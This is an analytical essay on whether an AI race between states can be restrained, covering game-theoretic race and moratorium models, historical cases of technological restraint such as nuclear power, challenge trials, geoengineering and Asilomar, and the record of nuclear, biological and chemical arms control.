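Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. Publishing everyone's capability can also be safer than keeping it private when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low.

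The model contains no agreements, so this result doesn't show that secrecy would help rivals who want to limit a race. They need some information about each other to know whether promises are being kept, and secrecy makes trust harder to build.

The model also assumes that somebody always finishes, and that no disaster can be worse than losing to the most hated rival. These assumptions largely exclude a decision to stop.

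### When a moratorium pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the disaster be much worse than defeat. Two of the seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or to pause. Four quantities decide what they do:

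- the capability gap, Δ, which is the frontrunner's lead;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control of the system, C, where a safe win is worth 1; and
- technological uncertainty, σ, which is larger when a lead in capability is a less reliable guide to who will win.

A safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

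P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that wins after pausing is always safe. One that wins after racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, but racing against a rival that pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Four outcomes are possible. Both states pause under harmony, and both race under preemption. Under trust, they either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Under subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

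Suppose two states are exactly level (Δ = 0), with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82%, for an expected payoff of about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9. So preemption follows if C is below 1.6, both states pause if it is above 8.9, and in between the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

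With a wide lead of Δ = 0.3, the frontrunner wins 95% of the time if both make the same choice. It should pause even if C is zero, because the 15% risk outweighs the extra chance of winning. This holds whatever the laggard does, so the frontrunner does not need to trust it. The laggard has little to lose, and racing alone raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%, which is worthwhile if C is below about 3.9. The result is subversion below that figure and harmony above it.

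Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both favour restraint. For the two evenly matched states, doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives less of an advantage. Reducing the prize W to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

### What the model takes for granted

A pause in this model is unusually attractive because it makes the technology perfectly safe and one of the two states still wins in the end. A real moratorium might last for years without solving the safety problem, and a state that expected this would have less reason to join.

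Treating each country as a single player also leaves out conflicts of interest within it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents face an election every four years and that politicians may sacrifice a long-term national interest to win one. A firm can also gain from racing even when its country loses, although a government can regulate its own firms, unlike foreign states. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional states to make a moratorium harder, in line with most of the results in *Racing to the Precipice*.

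Assuming that a catastrophe would hit both states makes unilateral restraint harder to justify, because a state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning and remains exposed to its rival's mistakes. If a catastrophe instead hit only the state that caused it, and left the other no worse off than an ordinary defeat would, the severity at which one state should pause while its rival races would fall from 8.9 to about 3.2 for two evenly matched states with σ = 0.1. Some accidents would mainly harm the country where they happened, and a cautious state should find those easier to avoid by itself.

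The most doubtful assumption is that both states know C and the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction is often about 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of outcomes that bad at 10% or more. The figure is a reasonable reading of very uncertain opinions, but the results are sensitive to it. If the risk were 5%, and racing gained correspondingly less speed, two evenly matched states could agree to pause only if C were at least 2.9, up from 1.6.

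The states might also disagree about C, in which case one that takes the danger lightly can draw the other into a race. Suppose one of two evenly matched states thinks C is 1 and the other thinks it is 5. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would pause if the first did, but it expects the first to race, and because 5 is below 8.9, it races too.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and that year's American executive order on AI safety. These are signs of concern but offer little evidence of how much a government would give up to avoid the risk. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

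### "Someone else will build it"

*The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, describes students who hear the case that superintelligence could be catastrophic and ask why anyone is still building it. The usual answer is that if we don't build it, a rival will.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state builds even when it is certain that its rival won't. A government that sincerely says it is building only because its rival will is therefore describing a trust game, in which both could stop. But the government may be insincere, and its rival cannot easily tell.

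The argument that competition rules out restraint also assumes that the rival's decision is fixed. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and so helps create the threat used to justify it. They add that racers tend to overestimate the prize and must give up some safety for speed. If a rival will race regardless of what others do, the first objection fails, but the other two still apply.

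Grace objects to the word "race" because it leads people to assume the payoffs of an arms race without checking them. In one of Grace's models, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed. The other side has a 50% chance of finishing first if it does the same, and no chance if it works only on safety. In the model, that side still does best by working only on safety, although most people would say it should race. Half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, and making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a 50% chance of finishing first with unsafe AI. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research, which a hostile or careless rival might not do.

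A more serious reply is that leaders act on the payoffs they think they face. Sweden's parliament paid for railways because of a war more than a thousand miles away, and few governments would calculate thresholds before responding to a report that a rival was about to build a decisive weapon. If leaders believe that coming second means ruin, they will race even if the true payoffs favour stopping. Grace partly agrees, accepting that holding back makes little sense if a rival has misjudged the game and is racing anyway.

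But mistaken beliefs can be corrected, unlike real conflicts of interest, and the rivals can talk to each other. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Such an offer is worth accepting only if each side can check what the other is doing. States that tried to limit nuclear and biological weapons repeatedly had trouble doing this.

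## Which valuable technologies have been held back, and how?

Rival states that agree to hold back a technology must check on each other, but a country doing so at home only has to enforce its own rules. Maas, who collected the 160 or so candidate cases of restraint, thinks restraint is more common than most people suppose. Kevin Kelly reviewed a thousand years of bans in The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a ban can only postpone a technology.

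### What the two surveys count

Kelly counted a prohibition only if a nation, a religious group or a whole culture had officially forbidden a specific technology. He found about 40 cases, including bans on crossbows, bathtubs, vaccines and television. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's three-hundred-year ban on ships for exploration. Most were far shorter, and prohibitions became shorter as technology changed faster. The forbidden technology usually did well somewhere else during the ban and later came back.

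Maas's list is much broader than Kelly's. A Soviet committee refused to continue OGAS, a planned national computer network, and conflicts of interest among senior officials ended French hovertrains. Nobody outlawed either technology, so neither would qualify for Kelly's list. Kelly's cases are mostly attempts to take away something that people already had or could see their neighbours using, while many of Maas's are decisions about technologies that did not yet have customers or manufacturers to defend them. Both writers can be right if it is easier to leave a technology unbuilt than to take it away.

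Kelly's evidence that bans are getting shorter is flawed because it includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began fifty years before Kelly compiled the figures could be included only if it had lasted less than fifty years. Recent bans would therefore look short even if the typical length of a ban had not changed since the Middle Ages. The total of 40 bans also does not show that societies find it hard to reject technologies, because most inventions frighten nobody and Kelly did not count the times when people wanted a ban and failed to get one.

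Maas's total could be too high or too low. Maas notes on Verfassungsblog that the survey may be an underestimate because it covers only publicly documented cases. Cancelled projects are harder to count than bans, which are recorded in law, because the only record of a cancellation may be a memo in a closed archive.

But the list also contains projects that had little promise left. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to cost and concern about risk, but by the time the United States gave them up, long-range missiles could reach the same targets. In Project Westford, the US military put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers protested and the project ended, but communications satellites were about to do the job better. The project may have ended because of the satellites rather than the protests, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

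### Did Japan give up the gun?

Both surveys include Japan's retreat from firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, but Kelly says it lasted a century and Maas says 250 years. They differ partly because the shoguns used several controls, which they tightened or relaxed over the decades, rather than a single ban with a clear beginning and end. They licensed gunsmiths, bought much of their output and restricted who could own a gun.

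The historian David Howell has described how farmers in Tokugawa Japan kept guns for hunting and for driving wild animals away from their crops. His account complicates Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which made Japan famous as proof that a country can give up a superior weapon.

The shoguns knew that guns worked, since guns had helped decide the wars that brought them to power. But after they had won, with no foreign enemy nearby, more guns would have been far more useful to a rebel than to them. The case is good evidence that a secure government can control who owns a weapon and let the skill of making it decline, but much weaker evidence that a society can give up something its rulers badly want.

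### Nuclear power

Modern cases are better documented, and researchers can roughly estimate how much people gave up. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a set of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, covers nuclear power, vaccine trials and geoengineering.

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Protesters blocked a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and local campaigns like that one grew into national organisations. No national law stopped the industry, though, and these organisations never defeated nuclear power outright in national politics.

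Reactors became much more expensive to build. Regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The first power reactors in the United States to be both started and completed after 1978 were the two newest units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Construction started in 2013, and the first of them began running in 2023.

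France, by contrast, announced a huge nuclear building programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without public or parliamentary debate, and reactors now supply about 70% of its electricity. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, notes that France and the United States both followed an ordinary learning curve until about 1970, when costs began to rise with each new plant. The rise was much steeper in the United States. Korzekwa blames regulation and public opposition, which raised the cost of each plant and reduced the number built, giving engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The high cost then discouraged further orders. This cannot be the whole explanation, because costs also rose in France, which kept building.

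AI Impacts estimates what the United States gave up by starting from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear power. Construction accounts for 80% of that, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so at Korean prices construction would come to $30 and the total to $60. Coal power costs between $70 and $160 on the same basis, and gas between $40 and $70. From this and a second set of estimates, AI Impacts settles on a saving of $20 over coal and roughly nothing over gas. A fifth of American generation is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so using reactors to replace that much coal power would save

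800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

It would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution and $30 billion of climate damage each year. If the reactors replaced gas, there would be no direct saving, and they would prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage each year. The estimate assumes that better rules would bring American costs close to Korean ones. This is doubtful because Korean builders also have practice from building reactors regularly.

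In Italy and Germany, voters and politicians openly chose to give up nuclear power after accidents abroad. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum, held soon after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany decided after Fukushima to close all its reactors, and shut the last one in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year to running costs, caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage and led to 1,100 early deaths a year. The estimated benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion.

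American rules applied only in America, but nuclear research seems to have slowed almost everywhere. An experimental molten-salt reactor in China follows an American design from the 1960s, and another that uses a bed of fuel pebbles follows a German plant that opened in 1967.

The long pause in American reactor construction now seems to be ending. In September, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). In November, it issued its third permit of the year for an advanced design, covering four pebble-bed reactors in Texas that will need a separate licence to operate (NRC, 2026). *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) links the September approval to a race by utilities and technology companies to meet soaring demand for electricity.

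AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the nuclear revival serves almost only AI companies and that its supporters are using a supposed race with China to discard safety limits from the Cold War. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defend the existing rules, including the assumption that a very small dose of radiation carries some risk. But Korzekwa's impression is that most scientists reject the regulator's radiation model. If Guerra and Khlaaf are right, some of the money that AI Impacts counts as lost paid for real safety.

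### Challenge trials for covid vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose far fewer volunteers to the disease, which can give an answer in about two months. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, so the method was neither new nor illegal when covid arrived. The campaign group 1DaySooner found 38,000 people willing to take part. But British officials didn't take their first big step towards a covid trial until 17 February 2021, according to Burrell's *First, Do Harm*. By then, several vaccines had already passed conventional trials.

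In the United States, institutional review boards, the committees that must approve medical research on people, hold most of the power to refuse such a trial. Congress set up the system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated. A board that approves a harmful trial faces disgrace. If it rejects a useful one, nobody can name the people who died as a result, and researchers cannot appeal. Companies, by contrast, can profit from moving faster. AI Impacts thinks that either Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions of dollars more by launching its vaccine two months earlier.

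Two months is also AI Impacts' main estimate of how much time challenge trials could have saved. The pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months. If that cost was spread evenly, saving two months would have been worth $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. Comparing American deaths before and after vaccines became widely available gives a much lower estimate of about 20,000 lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated the time saved at one to eight months and the benefit at 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

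These figures depend heavily on how quickly researchers could have prepared. AI Impacts says preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, and eight at the very fastest. If a team had begun in January 2020, just after scientists identified the virus, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have lasted until November, when Pfizer published the results of its conventional trial. To save two months, the team would have had to be ready by July. Getting approval takes up some of the preparation time, so the boards were part of the obstacle. But a permanent capacity to run such trials, set up before the pandemic, might have helped more than faster approval.

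AI Impacts also considers skipping most of the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to people with covid, which might have shown by May 2020 whether the vaccine worked. It calls this very speculative, because the volunteers would have faced more risk, factories might not have been ready, and the public might have trusted the vaccine less.

The restraint in this case applied to a method of testing, and the vaccines became available without it. The US government paid for research and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before any regulator had approved them, which probably brought widespread vaccination forward by months.

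### Solar geoengineering

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would use high-flying aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had the same effect, and cooled the Earth's surface by 0.2 to 0.6°C in the following year, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026). No country has tried the aircraft technique, although AI Impacts estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and that its benefit to the world would be $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

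Opponents of geoengineering intervened much earlier than opponents of nuclear power, while scientists were still doing basic research. The climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026), in *It's extremely controversial*, that the subject was taboo for a long time because people saw it as a way to discourage cuts in emissions. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published a journal article calling for research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* adds that the idea still remained on the fringes of climate research for several years.

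Outdoor experiments remained easy to stop. In 2015 a group of Harvard professors began planning one called SCoPEx, which would have released chalk particles from a balloon. Indigenous groups and environmental organisations opposed a test flight over Sweden, and the professors gave up the project in 2024. That year, the city council of Alameda, California, first learned from *The New York Times* of an experiment that sprayed salt water into the air to study how to brighten clouds. The council voted unanimously to halt it.

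Korzekwa argues that opponents' reasoning is circular, because they object to experiments partly for lack of evidence that geoengineering is safe, and that evidence is lacking because they have blocked the experiments. This is a fair criticism of opposition to small tests, which posed little danger. But a balloon flight could not have resolved the larger concerns, such as shifts in rainfall, or rapid warming if countries suddenly stopped geoengineering after decades of use. These dangers also make the estimate of trillions of dollars in benefits very uncertain.

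Start-ups have been harder to deter than universities. Make Sunsets, an American company that sells "cooling credits" online, launched its first balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022. After Mexico announced plans for a ban, the company moved its launches to Nevada and California. In 2025 it told the US Environmental Protection Agency that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of the gas in total, whereas the eruption of Pinatubo released roughly 15 million tons. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026, but *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that it has only 13 months of cash left.

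Stardust, a US-Israeli start-up, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell its technology to governments, according to Young (2026) in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. The newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reported that Stardust planned airborne experiments for April 2026 and wanted to be ready to deploy by the end of the decade. Poulin found it unclear whether the company had carried out any outdoor tests.

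The British public research agency ARIA also announced £56.8 million in 2025 for research on cooling the climate. ARIA reports that only one of the projects it funds has so far used ARIA's money to run an outdoor experiment, which tested ways to thicken ice in northern Canada. The programme's director defends the research in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026), arguing that cutting emissions is the only lasting solution but is happening too slowly.

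In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberately intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) notes that hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding of the field a few years earlier.

Governments have not agreed on how to respond to solar geoengineering. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither. Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment of the technique. Poulin says some of the recent state legislation confuses it with "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory about aircraft secretly spraying poisons.

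The taboo delayed research by decades but is now weakening. The harm from that delay is hard to estimate. Some researchers think the infrastructure for a full programme would take twenty years to build, so the main loss so far may be knowledge that governments would need if they decided to use the technique.

### Asilomar and mirror life

Molecular biologists organised a pause in some of their own research, whereas the taboo on geoengineering developed informally. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

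The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its federal funding. The accidents people had feared did not happen, and officials relaxed the guidelines over the following years. By 1982, American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

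Scientists lost little by pausing, which helps to explain why they kept to it. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Some researchers also feared that politicians would pass much harsher laws if scientists did not act first. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can organise a short delay, but nobody there asked them to give up the field.

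Scientists worried about mirror life are asking for more restraint. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that few natural predators might be able to control them.

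They recommended that nobody create such an organism unless compelling new evidence shows that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They thought the ability to make one was probably at least ten years away. The proposal would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs, and scientists are still discussing how close research should come to creating a living organism.

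Mirror life seems to avoid Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists identified a possible catastrophe before an industry existed. But it is a weak test of whether people can resist developing a tempting technology, because nobody has shown that a mirror organism is possible and few people have much to gain from one. It will become a stronger test if the research gets easier and someone outside this small scientific community wants to continue it.

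### Why restraint held

Korzekwa thinks that public attitudes to a technology and the rules governing it strongly influence whether anyone pursues it. A company that built a reactor without a licence, or a drug company that infected volunteers without permission, would lose its reputation and perhaps its business, as well as being fined. A norm with no regulator behind it is weaker. Disapproval from other scientists matters to a Harvard professor, who needs grants and colleagues, but it has not stopped Make Sunsets, which needs only customers and investors.

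Review boards and nuclear regulators also had a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for accidents but rarely for delays. Korzekwa thinks this is partly why they can block technologies worth billions of dollars. But this caution can end if politicians change what they reward. When the NRC issued the Texas permit, its chairman praised the agency for finishing the review on an 18-month schedule.

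Visible accidents gave opponents their best opportunities, although the public reaction had little to do with the number of deaths. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from accidents. Korzekwa is unsure how much accidents cause opposition and how much they give existing opponents something to cite. France kept its reactors after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, so an accident is not enough to hold a technology back. It is also not necessary, since scientists held back geoengineering and mirror life without one.

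It also helped that few people could have done the work. AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along* that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that if regulation stifles one of these centres, the work doesn't usually move abroad. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. Copying is much easier than inventing, which could help explain why Maas's projects went unbuilt while Kelly's bans failed.

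Geoengineering may need more resources than its low price suggests. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

Limits on deployment can prolong restraint, as they did for American nuclear reactors, because a technology that few people use may stay expensive and unfamiliar. This works less well if another country keeps building. Reactor construction costs rose in most countries after 1970 but not in South Korea, so a government that changes its mind can now look there for a cheaper way to build.

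Holding these technologies back did not require a police state. American reactor construction paused for about 45 years while the rest of the economy kept growing, and *Muddling Along* cites this gap to argue that ordinary institutions could sustain a long pause in other fields. It concedes that most historical pauses lasted about fifty years and that there is much less evidence for pauses of anything like a thousand years.

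### Was anyone really tempted?

These estimates of value describe what society as a whole gave up, but a company or government decides based on its own share, which may be small. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation.

The $16 billion saving from nuclear power is only 4% of the roughly $400 billion Americans spend on electricity each year, and it disappears if the alternative is gas. Most of the other benefits are cleaner air and a more stable climate, which a power company cannot sell. For geoengineering, AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, between 0.1% and 1% of the benefit to the world. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for a similar price or less. An oil company would gain little and might lose customers.

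Drug companies had more to gain from challenge trials, but Korzekwa questions whether even they would have gained much. Demand for vaccines was not changing quickly, so a company that finished two months early might have earned about the same amount, only sooner.

The objection is persuasive for geoengineering and for new American reactors, but it does not explain Germany's reactor closures. Those reactors were already producing electricity, and closing them added $1.6 billion a year to running costs, not counting any damage to health or the climate. Governments can also pay for benefits that companies cannot sell, as they did when they subsidised solar panels. If a government knows that a technology would save thousands of its citizens' lives and still rejects it, weak private incentives are only part of the reason.

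Stardust may provide a better test, because its investors expect governments to pay for geoengineering. If opposition collapses once companies can profit, the lack of a paying customer probably explains much of the earlier restraint. If governments still refuse, norms and fear of the risks must have mattered more.

None of these cases refutes the narrower claim by Barnett and colleagues about technologies that offer quick and overwhelming gains. Countries that went without reactors or challenge trials did not risk conquest, as a country that gave up a decisive weapon might.

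## How have rival states limited dangerous weapons?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to hand its bombs and factories to an international body if every other country agreed not to build bombs, but the offer failed. Rival states have since made narrower agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and have kept some of these agreements much better than others.

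### The Baruch Plan

The offer grew out of a report written for the State Department by experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the experts thought inspections alone could not stop governments from making bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

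President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to continue.

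The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order of Baruch's plan by putting disarmament first. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish their own violators under domestic law. The United States would therefore have given up its advantage first. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

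According to Zaidi and Dafoe, any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials saw little need for a deal because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch concentrated on the veto, which hardly mattered because other countries could go to war over a serious violation without the UN's permission.

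More skilful diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stock of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957.

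### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger, so his forecast is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without controls. But if Maas's count of 31 to 38 programmes is right, 22 to 29 of them ended without a lasting arsenal. Some of these were only studies, which are much easier to drop than a working weapon.

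The main treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised never to build any and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear sites, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. By then, both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

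The separate effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to judge, because countries with no interest in a bomb lost little by signing. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, inspections made it harder for members to start a secret programme, and the treaty gave other governments legal grounds to object to one.

Alliances reduced the need for nuclear weapons and gave the United States a way to apply pressure. American officials persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear programmes in the 1970s, partly by threatening to withdraw support. Such pressure works only while an ally values American protection and believes it will last.

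Some governments have used force against rivals' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Bombing can delay a programme, but it does not remove the knowledge needed to restart it, and it may make the target state want a weapon more. Iraq put more effort into a secret programme after 1981, and inspectors dismantled it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

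South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the white government was preparing to share power. Its decision shows that a state can give up working weapons, but also that this is easier when the threat that led it to build them has faded.

Non-proliferation has been a major success at limiting the number of nuclear states, but it is poor evidence that equally powerful states can restrain each other. Most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons programs were weaker than the countries urging them to stop, or relied on those countries for protection.

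### Two bans, with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

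Diplomats spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. But Syria joined in 2013 without declaring everything it had, and investigators later found its air force responsible for several chemical attacks. Britain blames Russia for a nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although Russia said it had destroyed its entire stock by 2017. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of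 a suspected violator, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

The chemical weapons ban has clearly worked better than the biological one, though inspections may not be the only reason. Governments negotiated it as the Cold War was ending, and many generals had come to doubt that chemical weapons were much use against troops with protective equipment. Large chemical stockpiles are also easier to find and count than biological research, which can look much like ordinary medicine. Governments may therefore have accepted chemical inspections partly because they were less intrusive than biological ones would have been.

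### When inspection is itself a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general theory of why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both gain from an agreement that preserves the same balance of power at a lower cost. A state can always prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but those inspectors also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

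In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches it. If a small discount for delay is left out, the first state will keep its promise only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, k is its cost, and G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed. τ is the chance of detecting an unfinished programme. S is the total benefit of the deal, which the watching state can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating, either before the weapon is finished or when it appears.

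If S is 5, G is 20, k is 0.5 and λ is 10%, the deal needs a detection chance of at least 22% per period. If the weapon is easier to build and λ is 20%, the required chance rises to about 63%. But inspections good enough to detect more than 40% of violations might reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. In that case, a deal is possible when λ is 10% but not when it is 20%, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

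If spies or satellites can detect enough cheating, states can limit weapons without inspections that might expose their military weaknesses. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their battleships, which took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. They could not agree on aircraft or armies, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and conscription could quickly produce soldiers. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain refused them, fearing they would reveal what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard" and make France doubt British promises of protection.

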